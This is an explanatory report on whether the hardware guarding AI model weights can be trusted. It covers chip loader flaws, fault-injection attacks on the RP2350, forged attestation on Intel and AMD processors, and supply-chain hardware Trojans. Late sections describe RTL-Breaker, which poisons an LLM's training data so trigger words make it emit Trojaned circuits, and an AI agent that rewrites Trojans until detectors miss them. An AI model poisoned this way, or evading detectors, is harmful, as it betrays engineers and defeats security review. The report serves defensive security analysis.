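Xilinx's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, which Starbleed did not affect, had a different loading flaw. For *JustSTART* (2024), Ender, Hahn and colleagues wrote 71 fuzzers, programs that feed a device many slightly altered inputs and watch for odd behaviour. With these, they rediscovered Starbleed on the older chips and found a way around the signature check on the newer ones. This bypass would let an attacker load a modified bitstream.

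This flaw is also in the silicon and cannot be patched, but owners can avoid it by enabling encryption as well as signatures. A limiter's designer could easily use signatures alone, since there seems to be little reason to encrypt a simple circuit that outsiders are supposed to inspect.

Wong suggested flash-based FPGAs, which keep the configuration inside the chip, as an alternative. But in 2012, researchers read the protected bitstream of one, the ProASIC3, through its debugging port, using either a bug or a backdoor. *SoK* (2026), a review of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, concludes that attackers can often break or bypass the protections on modern FPGA bitstreams.

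### A microcontroller built to resist faults

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi released the RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar and has unusually strong defences for its price. It runs only firmware signed by the chip's owner. Detectors are designed to sense glitches, which are sudden disturbances to the chip's operation. A second processor checks important steps of the startup code and adds random delays so that attackers can't easily time a glitch.

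Raspberry Pi then offered $10,000 in its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024) to anyone who could run unsigned code on the chip and use it to read a secret from the one-time-programmable memory, where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Nobody claimed the prize within the first month, so the company doubled it and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

Four entries succeeded, from Aedan Cullen, Marius Muench, Kévin Courdesses and a team at the security firm IOActive. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced that each would receive the full $20,000. Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found a fifth attack. All five attacks need physical access.

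| Found by | What went wrong | How they caused it | Repair in the next public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | The chip read a test value in place of its security settings | Cutting power to the settings memory | Changed circuits around the memory |
| Muench | A reboot command started unsigned code | Brief drop in supply voltage | New boot ROM |
| Courdesses | The signature check examined the wrong data | Laser pulse | New boot ROM |
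| Hextree | The chip failed to lock the secret before starting its USB update program | Two electromagnetic pulses | New boot ROM |
| IOActive | The stored bits themselves were partly readable | Ion beam and microscope | None, but owners can store secrets in a coded form |

Cullen exploited one of the chip's own defences. To detect power failures, the chip reads a known test value alongside each sensitive setting, because a fault should corrupt both. But when the memory lost power, it kept returning the last value read from it. If the power failed just after a test, the chip read the test value in place of its security settings. That value happened to enable debugging and start a different pair of processor cores, for which the chip had no signature check.

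Muench's attack skipped one instruction in a shared routine used for reboot commands, which was enough to start a program at an address the attacker had chosen. The designers had hardened the code that receives the command, but the shared routine runs later and relied on earlier code to check its input. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the glitch detectors did not prevent the attack because the designers had calibrated them for a 150 MHz clock and the USB update program runs on a slower one.

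Lasers and electromagnetic pulses avoid the detectors more simply, by confining the fault to a small area. IOActive notes that the chip has only four detectors, so such a fault may not disturb any of them. Courdesses built a laser system on a limited budget and published its manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (2025). Raspberry Pi then lowered its estimates of both the cost of a laser attack and the value of the detectors.

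The repaired A4 version came out in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reported fixes for everything except the IOActive attack. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock, but it had already sold over half a million of its own boards in the Pico 2 range, as well as chips for other companies' products.

In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026), a researcher at the hardware wallet company Ledger, broke the A4 version too. The attack targeted the setting that permanently disables debugging. The chip stores eight copies of this setting and treats debugging as disabled if at least three copies are set, which makes the stored value hard to corrupt. But while the chip is running, a single unprotected register can override the setting. Plin narrowed down the register's location with a camera that detects the faint light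 working transistors give off, then found two spots, less than two thousandths of a millimetre apart, where laser pulses turned debugging back on. After calibration, this took as little as five seconds.

The firmware locks the secret during startup, so debugging alone did not reveal it. Plin therefore restarted the chip in its rescue mode, which is meant for recovering devices with broken firmware. This mode halts the chip before the firmware runs, so the lock never takes effect. Plin concluded that firmware cannot fully prevent the attack. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) puts the equipment cost at about $250,000, and the attacker has to cut open the chip's package. The equipment would be a small expense for the state operations that the Security Level 5 draft considers, but they would still need to get hold of the chip.

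The encryption on the RP2350 has held up better. A second challenge, which began in July 2025, offered $20,000 for recovering a key by measuring the chip's power use while it decrypts firmware. Nobody had won after almost six months, and at that point Raspberry Pi made the task easier by switching off some of the defences (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). A commenter thought the prize was too low to attract the people who could win it, so the lack of a winner is only modest evidence that the encryption is strong.

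Attackers can also disable the sensors that FPGAs use to detect tampering. Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025), in *Chypnosis*, lowered the supply voltage of Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips so quickly that their transistors stopped switching while their memory kept its contents. The sensors meant to trigger a wipe of the secrets were circuits on the same chip, so they froze as well. The researchers could then read secret bits with a laser or with microwave signals sent through the power supply. The attack also requires laboratory equipment and physical access.

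An intruder who controls only the servers behind a limiter can't carry out these laboratory attacks. The attacks can still help a remote thief if the manufacturer puts the same secret key in every unit. A spy agency could buy or steal one limiter, extract the key and use it to forge bitstreams for the others. Signatures avoid this problem because the device needs only the public key, which can't be used to sign anything.

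### Why the loader is the usual target

Almost all these attacks went through the parts of a chip that load, update, restart or debug it. The exceptions, the IOActive attack and Chypnosis, read data directly from the silicon. None of the attacks depended on a mistake in the logic that does the device's main job.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. A loader has to handle a file before it can verify that the file is genuine, and Starbleed exploited a loader that acted on the file's contents before that check. Loaders also have far more modes than a byte counter, because they collect extra ones for maintenance and recovery. The backup feature in the 7-series, the special reboot command in the RP2350 and the rescue mode in A4 all helped attackers. Muench and colleagues list the dangers of complicated boot paths among the lessons of the challenge.

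However, the pattern also reflects where researchers look. Every 7-series FPGA contains much the same loader, so a flaw there affects thousands of products, while a mistake in one company's byte counter affects only that company's customers. Under the RP2350 contest rules, entrants also had to attack the signed startup process. The lack of published flaws in enforcing logic is therefore weak evidence that such logic is sound, especially since an ordinary bug such as a 32-bit overflow can make a byte counter fail. The pattern still suggests that checking the counter is not enough unless someone also checks the loader beneath it.

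### Updatable or fixed

Thrangrycat was possible because software could change the bitstream. Starbleed remains in older chips because the flaw is in the silicon, which can't be changed. An FPGA-based limiter can have both problems, since it usually combines a changeable bitstream with a fixed loader. Owners of the original RP2350 faced a related tradeoff, since they could block Hextree's attack by turning off the USB update program but could then no longer update the firmware over USB.

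Signed updates are the usual compromise. They would have stopped Thrangrycat if the Spartan-6 had been able to check signatures. But somebody has to protect the signing key from theft for as long as the device is in use, and an owner who loses the key can no longer update the device. The signature check is also usually in fixed hardware or a boot ROM, where JustSTART and Courdesses found flaws.

Making the fixed part smaller can limit that problem. Ender and colleagues describe a scheme in which the chip checks the signature of a small first bitstream, which contains the circuit that decrypts the main one. If researchers find a flaw in the decryption, the owner can install a better circuit. The signature check still can't be repaired, and the 7-series FPGAs lack the public-key signature check that the scheme requires.

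Signatures alone don't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw, because the old file still has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only go up. If the device keeps the number in one-time-programmable memory, each increase permanently uses up bits, so the number of increases is limited. The owner also loses an easy way to undo a bad update. If a new bitstream accidentally blocks all traffic, staff can't return to last month's version and have to wait for a corrected one.

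Attackers can also target the stored number. Many devices keep such numbers in a protected area of their flash storage, which accepts changes only with the right key. *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes using electromagnetic pulses on the microcontroller inside these storage chips to skip the key check. This again requires physical access, so it mainly matters if someone can tamper with the limiter in transit or inside the data centre.

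A physical write switch is a cruder protection, but more effective against remote intruders. It disconnects the electrical line that allows changes to the memory chip holding the bitstream or firmware. With such a switch off, root access to the Cisco router would not have been enough to alter the stored bitstream. The switch has to break the circuit, because if firmware only reads the switch's position, an intruder may be able to override it. The designer also has to disconnect the debugging port, because on many FPGAs an attacker could use it to load a bitstream directly, without touching the memory chip.

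The main drawback of a write switch is labour, because somebody has to visit every device for every update. The device is also exposed while the switch is on. Visiting them all would be impractical for Cisco, whose customers have routers all over the world, but an AI developer might have only a few dozen limiters in guarded buildings. The developer would still have to trust the person with the update file, but could require two people to be present.

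The remaining option is to make the device unchangeable and replace it when someone finds a flaw. The chips can be cheap, but a new version takes time. A4 arrived about seven months after the first challenge closed, even though Raspberry Pi was keen to fix the problems and had changed only the chip's wiring layers. Xilinx customers had to move to a different chip family to escape Starbleed, which usually means redesigning the circuit board and retesting the product. The replacement may also have flaws that nobody has found yet, as both A4 and UltraScale did.

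A fixed device with no update or debugging connection is probably the better choice for a limiter with one simple job. It has few functions that could need fixing, and a developer with a few dozen units can replace them all in days if suitable spares are available. Identical spares would have the same flaw, so at least some should use a different chip. Staff also need to decide in advance whether the AI model goes offline during a replacement or stays connected through a limiter known to be vulnerable.

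## Can attestation be trusted if the chip that signs it is flawed?

Attestation depends on a private key inside a processor staying secret. This makes it more fragile than an egress limiter, which can keep working even if an attacker knows its whole design. If someone extracts the key, the processor keeps running as before, and a developer who relies on its signed statements may never find out about the extraction.

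### From a secret in the chip to a key for the weights

Trusted execution environments let customers rent a computer without trusting its owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes them as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. AMD's version for server processors, SEV-SNP, protects whole virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software so that several customers can share one server.

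Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD's attestation works. For a developer who wants to run a model on a rented server, the steps are roughly these:

1. Each processor contains a random secret, the root seed, in one-time-programmable memory cells called fuses.
2. When the server starts, a small security processor inside the main chip runs its boot ROM. The boot ROM checks the next piece of firmware and derives a secret for the signing key from the root seed and the firmware's version number.
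3. When the developer's virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a fingerprint of its initial memory.
4. The security processor writes a report containing the fingerprint, the virtual machine's settings and the firmware versions, and signs it.
5. The developer downloads a certificate for the signing key from AMD. A chain of signatures leading back to AMD's own root key shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine AMD processor.
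6. The developer checks the signatures, compares the report with the expected values and, if everything matches, sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The report normally also includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Companies have begun to build products around the last step. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported on OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it could test the rules for releasing weights but not the hardware those rules depend on.

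### Why one stolen key is enough

The developer's check is purely mathematical, so it gives the same result whether the signing key is inside a processor or in a text file on a thief's laptop. A thief with the signing key can write a report describing a fully updated server with encrypted memory, sign it, and receive the decryption key on a machine with no protection.

The thief can also choose which processor to attack. If the developer accepts reports from any genuine processor of a certain model, a key extracted from a second-hand server that the thief owns is enough to sign one. The thief must still be able to receive the developer's reply, for example by taking over the software on the rented servers. But an intruder who has done that remotely could use a key that an accomplice extracted from a different machine, by physically tampering with it if necessary. The developer can block this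 by accepting reports only from processors on a list of known ones.

AMD's system has another layer of protection, which came from an earlier failure. In the first versions of SEV, a processor used the same signing key whatever firmware it was running. An attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and forge reports that claimed the newest version. SEV-SNP therefore uses a different key for each version. Starting from the root seed, the boot ROM repeatedly applies a hash function $H$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

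$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{v} = H(s_{v+1}).$$

Firmware version $v$ receives a secret computed from $s_v$. Version 10 can derive the secrets for version 9 and below by hashing further, but not the secret for version 11. Breaking old firmware should therefore reveal only old keys, and a developer who requires the current version should be safe. This holds as long as nobody gets the root seed.

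### A cheap device on the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. The attack avoids the processor's defences by monitoring the data that travels between the processor and the memory modules. A trusted execution environment encrypts this data before sending it, so an eavesdropper should learn nothing useful.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and copies the signals passing through. It works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals.

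The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't read a value but can recognise it when it reappears at the same address. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel switched to deterministic encryption to support as much as 1 TB.

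Recognising repeated values is enough to steal a signing key because of how the signatures work. The software picks a fresh random number $k$ for each signature. If $d$ is the private key, $h$ is the fingerprint of the message, $n$ is a public constant and $(r, s)$ is the finished signature, then

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n.$$

Everything on the right of the second equation is public except $k$, so anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can calculate the private key. The software signs by working through $k$ a few bits at a time and looking up one entry in a small table for each group of bits. The table has 16 entries if each group is four bits long. The researchers learned to recognise the ciphertext of each entry, and they recovered $k$ from the order of the lookups.

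The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system. The attacker must open the server to fit the board. The board can monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers modified the operating system's kernel to put the relevant data on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of its internal cache.

On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign individual reports. They could then certify their own signing keys and forge reports for both of Intel's trusted execution environments, SGX and TDX. The machine they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", so a customer checking for missing patches would have found none. The researchers said they could read customers' data and return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed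 attestation process" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the server's own software, but not from a device attached to the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys used by OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside a protected virtual machine. That breaks the virtual machine's secrecy, which may be all a weight thief needs, but it does not let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

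The researchers also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without extracting an NVIDIA key. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation for AI models, sign their own reports. The researchers took a report from a GPU in another computer and presented it as if it came from their own machine, alongside a forged Intel report. Together, the reports passed the checks even though a chatbot interface was running with no hardware protection. The GPU's report was presumably accurate, but the customer had no independent evidence of which machine the GPU was in.

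Outsiders can't easily judge the rest of NVIDIA's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered documents and experiments on the one open-source component, and can only speculate about parts that experiments could not reach.

Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail used similar devices on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also matched recorded ciphertexts to known values. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses while the server was running, so checks at startup did not catch it.

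### Physical attacks and the makers' threat model

In *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the research, Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption, so its existing chips could not be fully repaired anyway.

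The position of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA is consistent with what they promise. According to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, their assurances concern a server whose operating system an attacker has completely taken over. TEE.fail does not show that such an attacker can get into the secure enclave without physical access to the machine.

For model weights, how much this matters depends on who owns the servers. A developer with its own guarded data centre already has to keep strangers away from the machines, and attestation adds protection against network intruders. A developer who rents servers often wants attestation to replace trust in the owner, whose staff can open the machines. A state operation of the kind the Security Level 5 draft considers could probably also recruit a technician.

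*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three properties that people often confuse: encryption and isolation of memory, evidence of what software is running, and evidence of who has physical custody of the machine. Standard attestation provides the evidence about software and depends on the memory protections, but a customer has to establish custody some other way. Some blockchain projects, whose networks often accept servers from anyone, are now adding checks that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors. An AI developer could do this more easily, since it knows which companies it rents from. But somebody still has to inspect the machines, and a list of approved processors does not help if a technician fits an interposer after the inspection.

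### Breaking in with software alone

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that helps carry out its instructions. AMD releases microcode updates to fix bugs, and the processor checks that each update is genuine before loading it. Five Google researchers found a way to bypass this check and reported it to AMD on 25 September 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, is rated 7.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker needs administrator rights on the server to exploit it, but not physical access. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from anyone with those rights.

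The flaw arose because AMD used an unsuitable cryptographic function, CMAC, in checking signatures. To check a signature, a processor first reduces the data to a short digest, which is safe only if nobody can create other data with the same digest. CMAC lacks this property once an attacker knows its key, and the processor has to contain the key to do the check. Someone who recovered the key could create malicious data with the same digest as AMD's own, and the processor would accept it.

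AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode and, for some servers, new firmware that adds evidence of the fix to the attestation report. Customers can therefore tell which servers still have the flaw and refuse them, so attestation remained useful even though the flaw was serious. Ubuntu, which distributes the updates to Linux users, lists the underlying weakness separately as CVE-2024-36347 and warns that a full repair needs a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer.

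In May 2026, Shen and Qin described a more damaging attack on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They used a boot ROM flaw, which AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021, to run their own code on the security processor. The attack required control of the server and of the flash chip that stores its firmware, but an intruder can often rewrite that chip through the server's remote management controller. The versioned keys should have limited the damage, because old firmware should receive only old keys.

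AMD had blocked firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. A fuse can only change from 0 to 1, so an attacker can learn its value by trying to write a 1 and restarting the processor. The processor's signing key changes only if the fuse held a 0. The seed has only 256 bits, few enough to test one by one. AMD had designed error checks that should have caught such tampering but left them switched off.

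Shen and Qin also found a quicker way. They wrote the fingerprint of their own public key into another set of fuses, so the processor accepted firmware they had signed. They labelled that firmware version 255. At that version, the boot ROM applies no hashing before the handover, so the firmware receives the equivalent of the root seed. With either method, the attacker can calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

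AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that the company had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because versioned keys are meant to keep customers safe after someone breaks old firmware. Shen and Qin tested only Milan processors, so the attack may not work on newer ones. But a thief can run it on their own server, and a developer who accepts any Milan processor could not recognise the forged reports.

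### Old boot loaders with valid signatures

Many computers also have Secure Boot, a local check that refuses to start software without an approved signature. To let Linux run on these machines, Microsoft signs small programs called shims, which connect the motherboard's firmware to the operating system. SecurityWeek explains that developers fixed flaws in newer shims over the years, but older copies remained signed and trusted.

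ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, published in July 2026, identified 11 of these old shims. An attacker who could change a computer's startup files could install one and use it to run untrusted code before the operating system started. This worked on any machine that trusted a Microsoft certificate from 2011, whichever operating system it ran. ESET noted that the attack required no new vulnerability. In *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, Schneier (2026) relayed the assessment that novice hackers could carry it out.

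The Hacker News (2026) reported ESET's warning that Secure Boot keeps accepting programs signed with an expired certificate unless somebody has explicitly revoked them, so waiting for the certificate to expire would not have helped. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June, about four months after ESET reported them.

An attestation report can expose an old shim if the developer compares every fingerprint in it with those of the expected versions. Checking only that Secure Boot is on would miss the old shim, because its signature is still valid. Comparing fingerprints takes more work, since every legitimate update changes them. The comparison matters most for ordinary servers, because SEV-SNP already assumes that the host's startup software may be malicious.

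### What a valid report leaves out

Even if the signing key is safe, an attestation report covers only what the chip measured, usually at startup. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated attacks that change a running model's weights in memory. According to the Taiwanese report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attacks took less than a minute. One raised a model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan, and another led a model to tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the server's firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the possible entry points.

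A fingerprint taken at startup would not reveal such an attack, because the change comes later. The demonstrations involved sabotage, but someone who can write to the memory that holds the weights can often read it too. NVIDIA, which partnered with Eclypsium on the work, said that strong memory access protections block this route.

Such protections have to be switched on, however. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two attacks that flipped bits in the memory of NVIDIA graphics cards and then took over the host computer. They worked only when the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of memory a device can reach, was disabled, and that was the default BIOS setting. A developer would therefore want evidence that the IOMMU is on before sending any weights.

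Some inputs are also never measured. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who found that AMD's startup measurement did not cover the tables a server uses to describe its hardware to a virtual machine. Those tables can contain small programs, so a malicious host could use them to insert code into a protected virtual machine whose attestation report still looked correct.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the code is the version the developer expected, and that version could still contain bugs. A chip tampered with during manufacture could also sign a normal-looking report.

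### Revoking keys and what that cannot undo

When researchers find a flaw in firmware, the maker can usually recover by releasing a fix with a higher version number. After the update, an AMD processor derives a new signing key and AMD supplies a matching certificate. Developers then raise the minimum version they accept. Machines without the update can still sign reports, but only with old keys. AMD responded this way to several other attacks, including StackWarp, which could corrupt data or redirect programs inside protected virtual machines.

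| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel | Device fitted to the memory, plus control of the operating system | Key that can certify forged reports | None for existing chips |
| CVE-2024-56161 on AMD | Administrator rights | Malicious microcode | Microcode and firmware updates, visible in the report |
| Root seed extraction on AMD Milan | Control of the server and its firmware storage | Signing keys for every firmware version | None announced, and updates cannot replace a leaked seed |
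| Old shims | Ability to change startup files | Untrusted code before the operating system starts | Revocation list |

A higher version number does not help against a leaked root seed, because the thief can calculate the next key as easily as the processor can. The maker could revoke that processor's certificate, but only if it knew which processor's seed had leaked, and a thief who extracted a key from a privately owned server has good reason to keep the theft secret. A developer's safest response is to stop accepting all processors in that model range, which may mean replacing working servers.

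Revocation lists also have to reach the machines. ESET expects Windows computers to receive the shim revocations automatically and Linux computers to get them through a firmware update service. A weight enclave with no outside connection can't receive them either way, so staff have to carry the lists in. They have to do this repeatedly. In June 2026, Sarvepalli of the CERT Coordination Center described more signed boot programs that could bypass Secure Boot, including one from the motherboard maker Gigabyte, and told administrators to check that their revocation lists were current.

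Repairs can take months to arrive. AMD learned of the Milan boot ROM exploit on 6 January 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it secret until 12 May, partly because it affected another product range. For those 126 days, customers had no public warning that the old flaw was exploitable. A limiter capping outbound data at 100 kB/s would let through about 1.1 TB in that time, enough for eight copies of a 2 TB model compressed 16-fold.

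Revoking keys doesn't protect a model once a thief has its decrypted weights. The developer can train or modify a model to replace it, but the stolen copy will keep working. The developer may also be unable to tell whether a theft took place, because a forged attestation report looks the same in the logs as a genuine one. Records of which processor was in which building would help, as would an egress limiter's own count of outgoing data, provided that neither depends on the compromised key.

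## Could a supplier or a state put a backdoor in the chip?

The flaws in the Xilinx, Raspberry Pi and AMD chips all appear to have been mistakes. But a supplier, or a state that can pressure one, could plant a flaw on purpose. Whoever planted it would already know how to exploit the egress limiter on the day its owner installs it.

A backdoor is a way in that somebody deliberately added and hid from the owner. It differs from an accidental bug, such as a byte counter that is too small, and from a forgotten debug feature, which engineers built for testing and left accessible. Cisco (2020), for example, disclosed that a debugging option in the startup firmware of several router families let someone with physical access load altered software.

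Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, point out that many chip vendors include undocumented features for factory testing, and that an outsider who can only probe a finished chip cannot tell such a feature from a malicious one. An intruder can use either in the same way. The difference matters more after an attack, when the owner has to decide whether to trust the supplier's repair or any of its other chips.

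### The ProASIC3 dispute

Skorobogatov and Woods encountered this problem in the ProASIC3, the flash-based FPGA whose protected bitstream they read out in 2012. Its maker, Actel (later part of Microsemi), stated in its documentation that nobody could read back the contents of a programmed chip. The researchers tried undocumented commands on the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming, and found hidden functions that needed a secret key.

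The researchers recovered the key by measuring small changes in the chip's power use. They estimated this would take 2,000 years with standard equipment, but their device, built from less than $100 of components, did it in 32 hours. The key opened a factory test and debug mode. After working out what the control registers did, they could also read the customer's design. In a reply to Microsemi, quoted in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), they said the same key worked in every chip of four FPGA families.

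The researchers called this the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA. They thought the manufacturer had added it at the design stage, partly because they found traces of it in files that came with Actel's design software.

Microsemi replied that the key led only to an internal test facility, which the company had disabled in all shipped chips. Once a customer had programmed a chip, opening the facility also required that customer's passcode. The researchers answered that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer set a special fuse, which the company did not tell customers about. They could also extract the passcode with the same power measurements.

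In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), security researcher Robert Graham thought that the researchers who reported a backdoor and Microsemi, which denied building one, could both be telling the truth. He guessed that the chip had several levels of security and that the researchers had broken into a higher one, perhaps with a default key that customers did not know existed. But he also accused Microsemi of avoiding the real issue, which was that the researchers had read back a configuration the company said was unreadable.

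Many news stories blamed China, where the researchers said the chip was made. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies ever blaming China and reports that Microsemi later confirmed the function was a factory test interface.

The function seems more likely to have been meant for debugging than as a backdoor, since a company hiding a backdoor would hardly leave traces of it in software that it gives to customers. But the intent made little practical difference to anyone using the chip, because one key opened this privileged function across four product families, and according to Skorobogatov, only a new chip design could remove it.

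### Where a change can get in

Chip designers usually buy ready-made blocks for standard jobs such as Ethernet or memory control, and often cannot examine them fully. Graham suggested that Actel might have bought its JTAG circuit as one of these blocks without knowing everything it could do. A malicious seller could hide a function in a block, and every chip that used the block would contain that function.

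Design tools are another entry point, because they translate the engineers' RTL into a layout of transistors and wires that is too large for a person to check. Engineers now use AI models to write the RTL. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes a demonstration called RTL-Breaker, in which attackers plant examples containing rare trigger words in the public code used to train a model. When an engineer later asks for a "secure" or "robust" circuit, the model writes one with a hardware Trojan or a needlessly slow adder. The code is valid, so it can pass the usual functional checks.

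Most companies that design chips send the finished layout to an outside factory. An attacker could alter the file in transit, break into the factory's storage, or work at the factory. A single employee with access to the files might be enough, according to Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Graham thought it would be extraordinarily difficult for a factory to add a function as complex as the one in the ProASIC3. But it could much more easily flip one bit to turn a disabled debug feature back on.

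After manufacture, workers cut the chips from the wafer, test them and seal them in packages, often at another company. Someone there could swap in an altered chip or leave a test mode unlocked. The finished device then passes through couriers and warehouses, where anyone who can open the box can change the device's firmware or add a part.

Attackers can get in through firmware for as long as the device accepts updates, and some did not need to steal a signing key. SC Media's *Cisco warns IOS device customers on attack ‘evolution’* describes intruders who logged in to Cisco devices with valid administrator passwords and used the ordinary upgrade process to install malicious startup firmware.

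An attacker who changes a design block can reach thousands of customers, and the change is hard to find, but the attacker has little control over where the chips go. Someone who tampers with a device during shipping can choose the victim, but that device will differ from others of the same model, so the owner could in principle find the change by comparing it with another unit.

### Why testing misses a small Trojan

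A hardware Trojan often has a trigger, which keeps it inactive until some rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. In an egress limiter, the trigger could be a particular 64-bit pattern in a packet, and the payload could hold the byte counter at zero. An engineer who tested the device by sending a different pattern in each packet, at the full 14.88 million packets a second of a 10 Gbit/s line, would need

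$$\frac{2^{64}}{1.488 \times 10^{7}} \approx 1.24 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 39,000 years, to try them all.

Engineers can also compare a chip's electrical behaviour with that of a trusted "golden" chip, since extra circuits use power and slow signals down. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this typically finds Trojans down to 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the size of the original design. In a chip with 1.5 million logic cells (the small standard circuits that make up a design), a Trojan of fewer than about 150 cells would probably escape detection. Designers can build detection circuits into the chip, but a malicious factory can alter those too.

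Checking the RTL before manufacture has a similar weakness if the attacker can test against the same detector. Knechtel and colleagues report that one detector, TrojanLoC, scored 99% at finding modules that contained Trojans, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. But in a different experiment, called TrojanGYM, an AI agent kept rewriting its Trojans until another detector missed them, and succeeded 83% of the time. Knechtel and colleagues also describe a competition in which people with little hardware experience used AI agents to insert severe Trojans, so inserting one no longer requires a specialist.

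### Comparing a chip with its design file

The most direct check is to photograph the chip and compare the images with the layout its designers sent to the factory. Puschner, Kison and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). The chips had 3.4 million cells in total.

A red team created ten differences between each chip and its file. It changed the files instead of the silicon, which gave the blue team the same mismatches to find without the expense of making altered chips. In four places, the file showed a filler cell, which does nothing, where the chip had a working one. In the other six, the file showed a different working cell from the one on the chip.

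The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Their software checked whether each cell matched the one in the design file. Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells in the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust or debris caused 161 of them.

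Photographing each chip took 23 to 53 hours, although the areas were only about 1 to 2 square millimetres. A large AI accelerator measures about 800 square millimetres. At the rate for the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph the accelerator, and the accelerator's finer features would probably slow the work further. The inspection also destroys the chip, so the buyer can examine only a sample and has to assume the rest are the same.

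Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images to find out whether blurry pictures had caused the misses. They recorded the positions of each cell's vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise. Their software then flagged any cell that fitted another type better than the type named in the file. The table compares the two methods on the replaced cells.

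| Chip | Cells | Replacements found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replacements found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method found every change the red team made, but bright specks in the 65 nm images caused thousands of false alarms. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for cells that are easy to mistake for one another.

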